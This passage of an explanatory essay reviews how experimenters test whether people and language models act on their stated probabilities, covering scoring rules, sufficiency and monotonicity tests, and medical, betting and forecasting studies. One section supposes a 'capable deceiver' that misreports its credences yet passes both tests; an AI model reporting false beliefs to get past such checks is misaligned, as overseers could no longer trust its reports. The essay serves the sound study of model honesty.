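Experimenters can prevent this by tossing a coin to decide which response to pay for. A ticket holder who predicts rain then has a 60% chance of £10, compared with 50% for predicting a dry day. Rey-Biel instead made the payment for beliefs much smaller than the payment for moves.

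### Questions that leave the choice alone

Some questions give people a reason to choose badly, even if the experimenter pays for only one response. This happens when the answer depends on the choice, as with "How likely is it that you chose correctly?" Pęski and Stewart worked out when an experimenter can reward an honest answer without making a different choice more profitable.

One of their examples is a multiple-choice question. Suppose a student gives the four possible answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. She earns £1 for the correct answer, and up to £2 for accurately reporting how likely she is to be right. Under a scoring rule like Nyarko and Schotter's, an honest report earns an average of £2 × (1 − q(1 − q)), where q is her probability of being right. If she chooses the likeliest answer, she expects 40p for the answer and £1.52 for the report, or £1.92. If she chooses the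 answer she knows is wrong, she can report 0% and collect the full £2, so she earns 8p more on average by deliberately answering wrongly.

A different payment method, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism, removes the temptation. The student reports a probability r, and a computer draws a random number z between 0 and 1. If z is no higher than r, she wins the £2 if her answer is correct. If z is higher, she wins the £2 with probability z. She again does best to report her true probability, q, because that gives her whichever chance of winning is better. Her average payment for the report is now £2 × (1 + q²)/2, which increases with q. Choosing the most likely answer earns her an average of 40p for the answer and £1.16 for the report, while choosing the answer she knows to be wrong earns her nothing for the answer and £1 for the report.

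Pęski and Stewart prove that no system of rewards can always get a student both to answer a test as well as she can and to report truthfully how likely she is to have reached a fixed score. Suppose a test asks the same four-option question four times, and the experimenter then asks how likely she is to have got at least one right. She maximizes her expected score by giving the likeliest answer all four times. But if she gives a different answer each time, she is certain to get exactly one right and can truthfully report 100%. The experimenter can avoid this problem by asking for her expected score instead.

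Their general condition is that a question is safe if it asks for the average value of

X(a, s) = u(a, s) + d(s)

where a is the choice, s is the true state of the world, u is the payoff and d is any quantity that doesn't depend on the choice. Experimenters can also rescale the question for each choice. Asking how much somebody expects to lose compared with the best possible choice always meets this condition. Asking how likely their choice is to be the best one often doesn't.

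Questions about a fact that the choice doesn't affect, such as whether it is raining, are always safe in this sense. But the result concerns only the rewards. Asking whether it is raining can still draw somebody's attention to the weather and change what they do about it.

### Beliefs and behaviour outside games

Agreement is much weaker in everyday life. *Understanding Belief-Behavior Correspondence* (Granados Samayoa and Albarracín, 2025) cites a synthesis of earlier reviews in which the average correlation between beliefs and behaviour was 0.17 overall, 0.11 for health and 0.07 for the environment. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. If half of a group held a belief and half acted as the belief would suggest, a correlation of 0.17 would mean that belief and behaviour agreed for 58.5% of the group, compared with 50% by chance.

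These studies usually compare different people, who differ in many ways besides their beliefs. Someone who thinks vaccines work may live far from a clinic, and someone who doubts it may have an employer who requires vaccination. Granados Samayoa and Albarracín note that access to health services strongly influences whether people do what doctors recommend.

The questions are also often much broader than the behaviour. In 1977 the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein reviewed research on attitudes, meaning how favourably people view something. They found that attitudes predict behaviour well when researchers measure both for the same action, target, context and time. Someone's opinion of public transport is a poor guide to whether they will take the bus to work tomorrow, and asking what they think of taking that bus works much better. The games meet this standard almost perfectly,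 because players report what they expect a particular opponent or group of opponents to do in the same game they are about to move in.

Granados Samayoa and Albarracín apply a similar idea to beliefs. They argue that a belief affects behaviour only if the person infers from it what to do, and that this is easier with some beliefs than with others. They distinguish beliefs that something exists, beliefs that it has a certain quality, and beliefs that it will have a certain outcome. A belief about an outcome, such as "Vaccinating will protect my family", is close to a decision. Somebody who believes only that a disease exists must also conclude that it is dangerous, that a vaccine prevents it and that they should get vaccinated. People are more likely to complete such a chain of inferences when trying to decide what to do than when only gathering information, and Granados Samayoa and Albarracín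 predict that distraction will interfere most with long chains. Their account explains why the average correlation might be low, but much of it consists of predictions for researchers to test.

### A human baseline

The percentages from the games are hard to compare because random choices produce more best replies when there are fewer moves. A simple correction assumes that people follow their stated beliefs some of the time and choose at random otherwise. The share of the time they follow their beliefs is then the observed rate of best replies minus the chance rate, divided by 1 minus the chance rate.

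| Experiment | Moves | Best replies | Best replies by chance | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 76% | 50% | 51% |
| Manski and Neri | 2 | 89% | 50% | 78% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 33% | 28% |
| Rey-Biel | 3 | 67% | 33% | 51% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 25% | 58% |

After the correction, Nyarko and Schotter's players no longer appear to do better than Rey-Biel's, but the shares still range from 28% to 78%. The corrected figures are only rough, because people who make mistakes don't choose entirely at random.

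Perfect agreement is also an unrealistic standard for people who give different probabilities when asked the same question twice within seconds. A fairer test would compare how well their choices match their answers with how well their repeated answers match each other. To find out whether a language model acts on its stated beliefs as often as people do, an experimenter would need to give both the same game, with the same payoffs and order of questions.

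## How can the match be tested when the agent's wants are unknown?

In the games, experimenters could work out which move a player should make because they assumed players wanted money. That assumption is much harder to justify for a language model. An experimenter who doesn't know what an agent wants can't tell which choice its stated belief should lead to. Counting how often the agent's choices match its answers doesn't solve this problem, because habit alone can produce a high count.

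### Matches by chance

An agent's words and choices can match often even when they are unconnected, as with the agent that took an umbrella and said "Yes" on nine days in ten. If an agent says "Yes" with frequency y and independently takes the umbrella with frequency t, the expected match rate is yt + (1 − y)(1 − t). When both frequencies are 80%, this rate is 68%. It is also high when both responses are rare. An agent that says "Yes" on 5% of mornings and independently takes the umbrella on 5% will match on 90.5%, so a test about a rare disease could make almost any model look consistent.

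An experimenter can correct for chance here in the same way as for random moves in the games. An agent with the 80% habits would match 68% of the time by chance, so an observed match rate of 80% is only 38% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, because (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) is 0.375. Without the correction, even perverse behaviour can produce a fairly high match rate. If the same agent took the umbrella every morning it said "No", and left it behind only on mornings it said "Yes", it would still match 60% of the time.

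The correction does nothing about the agent's wants, however, so the corrected rate still counts faultless mismatches against the agent.

### Excuses for a single mismatch

An observer who can assume any utilities for the agent can explain any single mismatch by moving the decision threshold. If an agent says that rain is 90% likely but goes out without its umbrella, its threshold for taking one may be above 90%.

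It is hard to tell what a model wants from its decisions alone. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that different losses, meaning how bad the model takes each mistake to be, can explain the same medical decision if the model's probabilities also differ. The paper therefore asks the model how likely the disease is, treats the reply as the model's belief, and infers the losses from its decisions. This gives the right losses only if the model acts on the probability it reports, which is what a test of the match has to establish.

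A model can face a similar gap when it decides for somebody else. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes cases in which the evidence supports a probability but the prompt leaves out one of the utilities, so no decision follows. The researchers train a model to report the probability in these cases and withhold the decision. Similarly, a forecaster who knows the chance of rain can't tell a stranger whether to carry an umbrella without knowing how much the stranger minds getting wet or carrying one.

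Several choices together are harder to explain by unknown wants than a single choice is, provided that the wants stay the same. Carrying the light umbrella lowers the agent's utility by 1 and prevents a loss of 5 if it rains, so taking it is better than leaving it by 5c − 1, where c is the agent's credence in rain. Whatever the utilities, this difference plotted against c is a straight line, which crosses zero at most once. An agent that takes the umbrella at 5% and leaves it at 90% might be using it as a sunshade. But if it takes the umbrella at 5%, leaves it at 50% and takes it again at 90%, no fixed set of utilities will explain all three choices.

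A moment's carelessness could explain them, though, so the experimenter needs many cases and a standard that allows for occasional slips. Wilder says in *do llms have beliefs* that some standard is unavoidable, because anyone can rationalise any behaviour by attributing bizarre enough beliefs and preferences to the agent.

### An agent that roughly maximises utility

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a test that assumes nothing about what the agent prefers. They presented it in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, which they later revised as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. The experimenter collects cases in which the truth about p is known, such as patients with a confirmed diagnosis. For each case, the experimenter asks the model for the probability of p in one context window and for a decision in another, without revealing the truth in either. The experimenter then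 records the case description, the stated probability, the action and the true state.

The experimenter then asks whether any agent with fixed utilities could have produced these records while believing the probabilities it stated. Such an agent has a credence in each case and usually chooses the option with the higher expected utility, but with some randomness. The randomness must be unrelated to the case itself, which rules out an agent that becomes careless only when it is about to rain.

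Economists often use a formula called the logit to describe such choices. For an agent with the light umbrella, one version is:

probability of taking the umbrella = 1 / (1 + e^−(5c − 1))

This agent takes the umbrella 27% of the time when it is certain the day will be dry, 50% when its credence in rain is at its threshold of 0.2, and 88% when its credence is 0.6. The test doesn't depend on this formula. In the revised version, the agent picks a mix of options, such as taking the umbrella on 70% of similar mornings, to maximise its expected utility minus a penalty. The penalty depends only on the mix and can represent habit, effort or a taste for variety.

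Two conditions follow from this definition, and both can be checked without knowing the utilities.

### Sufficiency

*Sufficiency* means that once an observer knows the stated probability, the agent's action gives no further information about whether p is true. If the agent acts on the probability it states, everything it knows about p reaches its choice through that number. With a for the action, s for the true state and r for the stated probability, the condition is:

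Pr(a | r, s) = Pr(a | r)

The left side is how often the agent takes an action, given its stated probability and the true state. For any given stated probability, this frequency must be the same in both states.

Suppose an agent says "40%" on 200 mornings, and it rains on 80 of them. The table shows two ways the agent could have taken its umbrella on 100 of these mornings.

| | Took the umbrella on 80 rainy mornings | Took it on 120 dry mornings |
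|---|---|---|
| Meets the condition | 40 (50%) | 60 (50%) |
| Violates the condition | 70 (87.5%) | 30 (25%) |

In the second row, the agent's umbrella choice predicts rain much better than its answer does. The agent seems to have known something about the weather that its "40%" left out. For example, its credence might have been 0.1 on half of the mornings and 0.7 on the other half, while it said "40%" on all of them. If its credences were accurate, it rained on 10 mornings in the drier half and 70 in the wetter half. An agent that took the umbrella only in the wetter half would produce the figures in the second row. A match rate could not distinguish the two agents, because they gave the same answers and took the umbrella equally often.

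The condition does not require accurate beliefs. If it had rained on 160 of the 200 mornings, "40%" would have been a poor forecast, but an agent that took the umbrella on 80 of the wet mornings and 20 of the dry ones, half of each, would still have passed. The condition also does not require a sensible attitude to risk. Some people treat a 5% probability as though it were 15%. Yamin and colleagues show that a fixed distortion of this kind can't explain a violation, because the agent's choices still depend only on its stated probability and chance.

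If an agent's wants change from case to case, its choices can be correlated with the outcome even among cases where it states the same credence. Suppose an agent minds getting wet more on cold mornings, and doesn't realise that rain is also more likely on those mornings. Among the mornings when it says the chance of rain is 40%, it takes its umbrella more often on the cold ones. It will therefore rain more often on the mornings it takes the umbrella than on the others, even though it reported its credence honestly each time.

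### Monotonicity

*Monotonicity* means that as the agent's stated probability of p rises, its choices shift towards options that do relatively well if p is true. For example, it should take an umbrella at least as often when it says rain is likely as when it says rain is unlikely. An agent that takes the umbrella on 20% of mornings when it states a 10% chance of rain, 70% when it states a 50% chance and 40% when it states a 90% chance violates the condition whatever it wants.

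With more options, some may become more popular and then less popular even if the agent's choices match its stated beliefs. Suppose the agent can also wear a raincoat, which is less trouble than an umbrella but leaves its legs wet. The last column of the table gives d, the utility of each option in rain minus its utility on a dry day.

| Option | Utility in rain | Utility on a dry day | d |
|---|---|---|---|
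| Umbrella | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Raincoat | −2.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Neither | −5 | 0 | −5 |

Going out with neither is best if rain is unlikely, the raincoat is best in the middle, and the umbrella is best if rain is very likely. The condition concerns the average of d over the agent's choices, weighted by how often it makes each one. With q(a | r) for the share of mornings on which it picks option a after stating r, the average is:

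m(r) = sum of q(a | r) × d(a) over all the options

Monotonicity requires that m(r) never falls as r rises. m(r) doesn't fall in the next table, although the raincoat becomes more popular and then less popular.

| Stated chance of rain | Umbrella | Raincoat | Neither | m(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 30% | 60% | −3.45 |
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 20% | −1.75 |
| 80% | 70% | 25% | 5% | −0.63 |

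The reason for the condition is easiest to see by swapping the agent's habits. Suppose an agent with the light umbrella takes it on 90% of the mornings when it states 20% and on only 30% of those when it states 80%. If it acted on these probabilities, its expected losses would be 1 on the first kind of morning and 3.1 on the second, or 4.1 in total. By exchanging the two habits, it would reduce the total to 2.3. Habit and effort can't explain why it failed to do so, because their cost depends only on the mix of options, and the agent uses the same two mixes either way. An agent that roughly maximises utility would have made the exchange already. (For more complicated beliefs, about several possible states of the world, the proof compares exchanges around a whole circle of cases, and the condition is called cyclic monotonicity.)

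An experimenter who doesn't know the utilities doesn't know d either, and has to look for values of d that fit the agent's choices. Yamin and colleagues group the cases by stated probability and search by computer for values that make m(r) rise at every step where the agent's choices change. If the search finds them, the agent satisfies the condition strictly. If some values keep m(r) from falling but none make it rise at every such step, the agent satisfies the condition weakly. If m(r) falls somewhere for every set of values, the agent violates the condition.

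Weak satisfaction can be very easy to achieve. Suppose the agent never wears the raincoat, but the experimenter keeps it in the calculation. The computer can assign the same value of d to the umbrella and to going without, which keeps m(r) level however erratically the agent chooses between them.

### What it takes to pass both tests

The main theorem of the revised paper is that sufficiency and monotonicity are together necessary and sufficient for the records to fit an agent of this kind that believes what it states. If such an agent acts on its stated probabilities, its records will satisfy both conditions. If the records satisfy both, then some such agent could have produced them while sincerely holding every probability it stated. (The theorem excludes an agent that cares about nothing, which might as well do anything.)

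Yamin and colleagues prove the second half by constructing an agent whose beliefs are the stated probabilities and whose utilities come from the values of d. An established theorem about convex functions then guarantees that some cost function for mixing options makes the observed choices optimal for those beliefs. The constructed agent draws each action at random with the observed frequencies. Because the real agent's actions carried no extra information about the true state, the constructed agent's actions are related to the true state in the same way. The cost function may leave the agent indifferent between several mixes, so this half of the theorem uses a slightly looser definition of the agent than the original one.

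The theorem implies that if the records violate either condition, no agent of this kind could have believed the stated probabilities and acted as the model did, whatever its utilities were. The experimenter can therefore rule out unusual preferences as an explanation for the mismatch.

A pass is much weaker evidence. An agent that takes the umbrella every day passes both tests, since its choice reveals nothing about the weather and never shifts in the wrong direction. An agent that states random probabilities and tosses a coin to decide about the umbrella also passes the sufficiency test. So an experimenter also needs to check how much the agent's choices change as its stated probability changes.

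A capable deceiver could also pass. Suppose an agent always reports the square of its credence, saying "25%" when its credence is 0.5 and "81%" when it is 0.9. Each stated number corresponds to exactly one credence, so the agent's actions add no information about the weather beyond what its report gives. It also takes the umbrella more often as the stated number rises, so it passes both tests even though almost every report is false. Comparing its reports with the rainfall would show that they were too low, but an honest agent that underestimated the chance of rain would look the same. A more committed deceiver could invent its probabilities and act on them for as long as the test lasted, though it would sometimes get wet.

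### Four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four diagnoses. For structural heart disease, they used records of more than 100,000 patient encounters from Columbia University Medical Center. For diabetes or prediabetes, they used a large telephone survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. For fever in children and colic in crying infants, they used probability models built by a pediatrician. In the heart disease task, they chose cases whose true probabilities were spread roughly evenly from 0 to 1, which keeps easy cases from inflating the score.

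The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5 with high and minimal levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025. Each of the 16 model-task pairings had 200 cases, repeated five times. A typical prompt described a man in hospital, aged 50 to 69, with a particular abnormality on his electrocardiogram, and asked for the probability that he had heart disease. The decision prompt gave the same description and asked whether the model could make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. They counted a "No" to the first question as deferring, a third option besides diagnosing the disease and ruling it out.

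Every pairing failed the sufficiency test. To measure by how much, the researchers estimated the *conditional mutual information* between the action and the true diagnosis. This is how much an observer who already knows the stated probability learns about the diagnosis from the action. It is 0 if the action adds nothing and, measured in nats, at most about 0.69 for a yes-or-no diagnosis. The umbrella agent that violated the condition would score about 0.21.

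| | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Infant crying | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| Fever | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Diabetes | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

With 1,000 records for each pairing, even a small departure from 0 can be statistically significant, so the sizes of the departures are more informative than the count of 16 failures. The departures range from almost 0 for GPT-5 on diabetes to large for Llama on infant crying.

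The first version of the paper also measured the size of the mismatch in another way. A program predicted each action from the stated probability alone, then from the stated probability and the true diagnosis. If sufficiency holds, adding the diagnosis should not improve the predictions. It reduced the prediction error by 23% for DeepSeek on fever and by 16% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on heart disease, but made no clear improvement in four of the 16 pairings of model and task. One of those four was Llama on infant crying, the worst case in the table. The two measures disagree enough that neither gives a reliable ranking of the models. On all four tasks, adding the diagnosis improved the predictions less for GPT-5 with high reasoning than with minimal reasoning, which suggests that reasoning brought its stated probabilities closer to the ones behind its decisions.

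A violation may not mean that a model is withholding something. The models never saw the diagnosis, so it could help predict their decisions only by correlating with something in the patient's description. The researchers therefore gave the prediction program the description too. The improvement from adding the diagnosis generally shrank but remained clear in 12 of the 16 pairings, and the researchers concluded that the description did not explain all of the inconsistency. But the diagnosis would add nothing if the program used the description perfectly, so some of the remaining improvement may come from the program's limits.

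Unsteady answers are another possible cause. When the researchers repeated the same question about the same patient, the stated probabilities typically varied by about 10 percentage points. If a model gives 30% in one conversation and 50% in another, either number may be a poor measure of what guided its decision in a third. If so, the decision will carry information that the number lacks, just as it would if the model had concealed something. Smolin and Wilder provide some support for this explanation. They infer a single underlying belief from many responses and find that the outcome usually adds little for capable models.

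Poor calibration doesn't explain the failures. The researchers replaced each stated probability with one adjusted to fit how often patients had the disease, then repeated the test. All 16 pairings still failed, and in 15 of them the estimated violation grew. This makes sense because such an adjustment can merge two different stated probabilities into one but can't restore information the original number left out.

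The models did much better on monotonicity. Nine of the 16 pairings satisfied it strictly, six satisfied it weakly, and one violated it. The first version of the paper used a simpler test that compared two options at a time. When the options were diagnosing the disease and ruling it out, only Llama on diabetes showed any significant violation, in half of the comparisons between groups of cases. Violations were more common when one of the options was deferral, with rates of up to 33%, perhaps because deferring is an in-between option like the raincoat. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no significant violations on any task.

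So when one of these models raises its stated probability of the disease, a user can usually expect it to become more willing to diagnose it. The exact probability is less reliable, because the model's decisions often reflect something about the patient that the stated probability does not. In a later essay, Wilder, one of the researchers, writes that strong models come close to satisfying such conditions, and that it is useful to say they have beliefs in simple tasks like this.

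### Probabilities that contradict each other

An agent can act faithfully on its stated probabilities even if they contradict each other. Suppose an agent says that there is a 50% chance of clouds, a 70% chance of rain if it is cloudy and a 10% chance of rain if it is clear. The probability axioms then require it to put the overall chance of rain at 40%:

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4

An agent that gives a 30% chance of rain and a 30% chance of no rain has broken the rules of probability, because the two should add up to 100%. Its choices may still match what it says about rain. It may take an umbrella exactly as often as an agent with a credence of 0.3 should, then, when it sees clouds and raises its answer to 70%, as often as an agent with a credence of 0.7 should. Another agent could state probabilities that add up correctly and ignore them when deciding whether to take an umbrella.

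Yamin and colleagues checked the models with the same calculation. They asked for the probability of a disease, the probability of each possible value of some other fact about the patient, and the probability of the disease given each value. They divided the gap between the two sides of the equation by the stated probability of the disease, which would give 33% for the agent that said "30%". The language models' gaps were typically much larger than those of a standard prediction program trained on the true probabilities, and no model was best throughout. Models that did better on the tests linking beliefs to decisions did not consistently do better on this one, so the researchers suggest that the two kinds of consistency may be different properties. Four models are too few to rule out a weaker connection, but the umbrella example shows that neither property guarantees the other.

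Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a model's stated probability changed when they told it how they would score the answer. An agent's belief about a patient shouldn't depend on the scoring. For three of the models, the probabilities moved about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the question. Llama's moved by about 22 percentage points, more than twice its usual variation. One of the scoring rules penalised the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Under this rule, an agent that cared only about its score would always say 0% or 100%, whichever was nearer to its credence. The three steadier models did not do this. Yamin and colleagues also cite a 2022 experiment by Ronayne, Veneziani and Zame in which more than half of the human participants failed a test of whether their beliefs stayed the same when the prizes changed.

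Contradictory probabilities can still be costly to an agent that acts on them, because a bookmaker could make a Dutch book against it.

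## How well do language models' choices match their answers?

Two recent studies seem to disagree, but they tested different models on different tasks and held them to different standards. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reported in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* that models often bet against their own forecasts. Smolin and Wilder reported in September 2026 that an observer can predict most of a strong model's decisions from its stated probabilities.

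### Bets on a coin and on the future

Pal and colleagues released their paper in November 2025 and revised it in 2026 as *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small). All seven date from 2024 or 2025, so the results cover an older generation.

A model might bet against its forecast only because it is bad at working out bets. To check for this, the team first offered each model a bet on a fair coin. The model had $100, and the market put the chance of heads at 25%. At that price, a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 25 cents and is worth 50, so the model should bet on heads. If its goal is to have as much money as possible on average, it should bet all $100. If its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, it should follow a rule called the Kelly criterion. With p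 for its credence in "Yes" and m for the market price, the rule is:

share of capital to bet on "Yes" = (p − m) / (1 − m)

For the coin, this fraction is 0.25 / 0.75, so the model should bet a third of the $100. When p is below m, the model should instead bet (m − p) / m of its capital on "No".

GPT-4o and both Gemini models made the ideal bet every time, even though the prompt contained a mistake. It gave $13.30 on "No" as the right bet for a credence of 15% and a price of 25%, when the formula gives $40. GPT-4o mini, Mistral and Llama always chose the right side but sometimes bet the wrong amount, and Gemma chose the wrong side in two of four bets. So if GPT-4o or the Gemini models bet badly on real questions, it is probably not because they can't calculate the right bet.

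The real questions came from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Pal and colleagues used 366 questions that opened after the models' training data ended, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They measured each model's confidence from the number it stated and from its token probabilities. Then they offered the model a bet priced at Metaculus's forecast, which was 45.4% for the revenue question. In the prompt, they warned the model that the market was "inefficient" and told it to form its own estimate before comparing that estimate with the price.

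At most 79% of the time, a model bet on the side its belief favoured, whichever utility the prompt specified and however the team measured its confidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet against their beliefs on a majority of questions. When the prompt specified logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the ideal than if they had bet nothing or treated every event as 50% likely. The sides the models chose under the two kinds of utility had a correlation of about 0.85 to 0.9, so they were not betting at random.

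A rate of 79% is close to that of Nyarko and Schotter's students, who also had two options and chose the best reply to their stated beliefs 76% of the time. The rates below 50% are surprising because they are worse than chance.

### Which side should the model take?

If a model gives "Yes" a 70% probability and the market price is 85%, "No" is the right bet, even though the model rates "Yes" as more likely. A "Yes" ticket costs 85 cents and is worth 70 by the model's estimate, while a "No" ticket costs 15 cents and is worth 30. Pal and colleagues define the right side as the one that offers better odds than the model's own belief, so they would correctly count "No" as a match.

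A harder problem is that the model may revise its estimate after seeing the price. The following check is not from the paper. If the model gives the price and its own estimate equal weight, it moves from 70% to 77.5%. It should still bet on "No", because that is still below the price of 85%. The same is true for any average that gives its own estimate some weight. But the Kelly bet falls from $17.65 to $8.82, so a model that revised its estimate this way would seem to bet the wrong amount on the right side.

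Other ways of learning from the market could change which side the model should bet on. A model that trusts the market completely has no reason to prefer either ticket, but the prompt requires a bet, so its choice would be uninformative. A model's probability might also end up above the price if it thinks the forecasters have evidence it lacks. Suppose it would have said 50% with no evidence, and that its evidence and theirs are entirely separate. The combined odds are then (70/30) × (85/15), or about 13 to 1, which is a probability of 93%, so the model should bet on "Yes". Such complete separation is unlikely, since at least 100 people had forecast each question and had probably considered most of what the model knew.

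Complete trust in the market would produce matches about half the time, so it can't easily explain rates well below half. A habit of copying the only worked example in the Metaculus prompt, a bet on "Yes", could explain them. A model that always bet "Yes" would match its own beliefs on just 40% of questions if its forecasts were above the market price on 40% of them. Pal and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the inconsistency may come from poor methods of measuring a model's confidence.

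### Looking things up and standing firm

The revised paper adds the trivia test, in which a consistent model should search less often when it is more confident. The team asked the models 400 questions, such as which sport besides football Jim Brown excelled at in college, and told them that the search tool was reliable.

In another test, a user challenged the model's answer, for example by saying "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect." The questions covered computer code, short facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics. A consistent model should keep its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones.

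Neither task has an obvious decision threshold, so the team scored only the order. For the challenges, they sorted each model's answers by confidence into ten equal-sized groups and calculated how often the model stuck to its answers in each group. A score of +1 means the model stuck to its answers more often in each group than in the less confident group before it, and −1 means the reverse. The size of the increase doesn't affect the score, so a model whose rate of sticking rises steadily from 50% to 59% gets the same perfect score as one whose rate rises steadily from 5% to 95%.

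| Model | Score using token probabilities | Score using repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | not tested |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.56 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | not tested |
| Mistral Small | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.59 |

The two GPT models did best here, although they had often bet against their own forecasts. The scores also depend heavily on how the experimenter measures confidence. On short factual questions, changing only the measure from token probabilities to repeated sampling raised Llama's score from −0.89 to 0.64.

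Pal and colleagues improved some of these scores. Telling models to stick to beliefs they were confident in and be flexible about the rest raised Llama's sampling score from 0.59 to 0.75. Changing the numbers inside the network as it ran raised Mistral's score on the science questions from −0.47 to 0.46.

The revised paper gives little evidence that better-calibrated models behave more consistently. The correlation between consistency and calibration averaged 0.17 across the tasks, compared with 0.51 between consistency and task performance. In the first version, models whose token probabilities were better calibrated tended to bet further from the ideal, with correlations of −0.46 and −0.25 for the two kinds of utility. These figures are weak evidence, because with only seven models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A fairly strong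 link could therefore have gone undetected.

The first version also tested how models revise their beliefs. The team showed each model part of a patient's record, asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the rest and asked again. Every model except GPT-4o predicted the diagnosis less accurately with the full record. A confidence reading that becomes less accurate with more information may be a poor standard for judging a model's choices.

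### Inferring one number from many responses

For each case, Smolin and Wilder suppose that one hidden number, z, underlies all 16 of the model's responses, rather than treating any single answer as the model's belief. This number runs from 0 to 1 and represents how likely the model takes p to be. They then ask how well an observer who estimates z from some of the responses can predict the others.

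Their formula for a yes-or-no decision can be written with odds, where a probability of 0.2 has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25:

odds of acting = (odds of z / odds of the threshold)^β

The exponent β measures how sharply the model's behaviour changes around its threshold. Suppose the threshold for recommending a kidney test is 0.2 and β is 2. If z is 0.5, the odds of recommending the test are (1/0.25)², or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If z is 0.2, the probability is 50%, and if z is 0.1, it is about 16%. With a much larger β, the model would recommend the test almost every time above the threshold and almost never below it. Stated probabilities follow a simpler formula, in which they scatter around z and equal it on average.

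A single hidden number, z, could encode any behaviour if the formulas were flexible enough. Smolin and Wilder therefore require that a higher z always makes the model more likely to act and to report a higher probability. They also tried looser formulas, and two hidden numbers instead of one, but the predictions were almost the same.

They estimated the thresholds and other settings from 400 of the 500 cases in each field and tested the predictions on the other 100. For each test case, they inferred z from the model's three probability judgements and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions. They then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements.

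One measure of the predictions' accuracy is *concordance*, which pairs a patient for whom the model recommended the test with one for whom it didn't. Concordance is the share of these pairs in which the predictions gave the first patient the higher chance of a recommendation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three fields. The predictions also explained 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' responses.

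The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, small enough to run on a laptop, to GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Scores broadly rose with general capability, and the weaker models were much harder to predict. The strong models nearly followed a rule of acting whenever z was above a fixed threshold, while the weak ones became only gradually more likely to act as z rose. The researchers dropped any case in which a model failed to give all 16 responses in the required format. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but less than 1% for either GPT-5.6 model, so the comparison leaves out some of the weaker models' worst performances.

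### How much one answer is worth

Asking a model 15 questions to predict its reply to a 16th is impractical, so Smolin and Wilder also tested how well the observer would do with only the stated probability. They compared this concordance with the one from all the other responses, after subtracting from each the 0.5 that guessing would achieve. For example, if all the other responses gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the single answer would recover 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, of the predictive value.

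For the best models the share was over 90%, so someone who wants to know what such a model will decide in a case of this kind loses little by asking it once for a probability. Weak models' choices were less consistent, and a single stated probability was a significantly worse summary of the consistency they did have.

In these tests, the observer had already seen the model make each kind of decision in other cases. Smolin and Wilder also ran harder versions without this experience. In one, the observer learns from two ways of describing the stakes and predicts choices under a third. In another, it learns from two fields, such as medicine and Werewolf, and predicts choices in the remaining one. A final version changes both the field and the description. The observer has to assume that the model will use whatever threshold the prompt implies, with the same small adjustments everywhere.

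Predictions for the most capable models remained accurate, with concordance close to 1 and roughly 60% to 80% of the variation explained. Predictions for weaker models were clearly worse than before. An observer can evidently learn how a weak model behaves in a familiar kind of decision, but much of that knowledge does not apply to a new kind.

### The same stakes in three framings

The three ways of describing the stakes are a probability threshold, the relative costs of the two errors, and a bet. Smolin and Wilder matched them so that an agent that maximises expected points, or minimises expected cost, should make the same choice in all three. In one matched set, the threshold is 10%. For a patient with a 15% chance of kidney disease, the calculations are:

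| Framing | Instruction | Calculation at 15% | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 10% | 15% is above 10% | Screen |
| Error costs | Missing the disease is nine times as bad as a needless test | Not screening costs 9 × 0.15 = 1.35, and screening costs 0.85 | Screen |
| Bet | Gain 9 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not | 9 × 0.15 − 0.85 = a gain of 0.5 | Accept |

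Other matched sets had thresholds of 5%, 20% and 33.3%. For each framing, the researchers estimated the threshold the model actually used, meaning the value of z at which it was as likely to act as not.

Weaker models' thresholds shifted with the framing and often didn't match the instructions. Many needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent choice in another framing. Such a model might recommend screening the patient in the table but decline to bet that he has the disease. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds were plotted, followed the instructions most closely. Framing had little effect on the strongest models.

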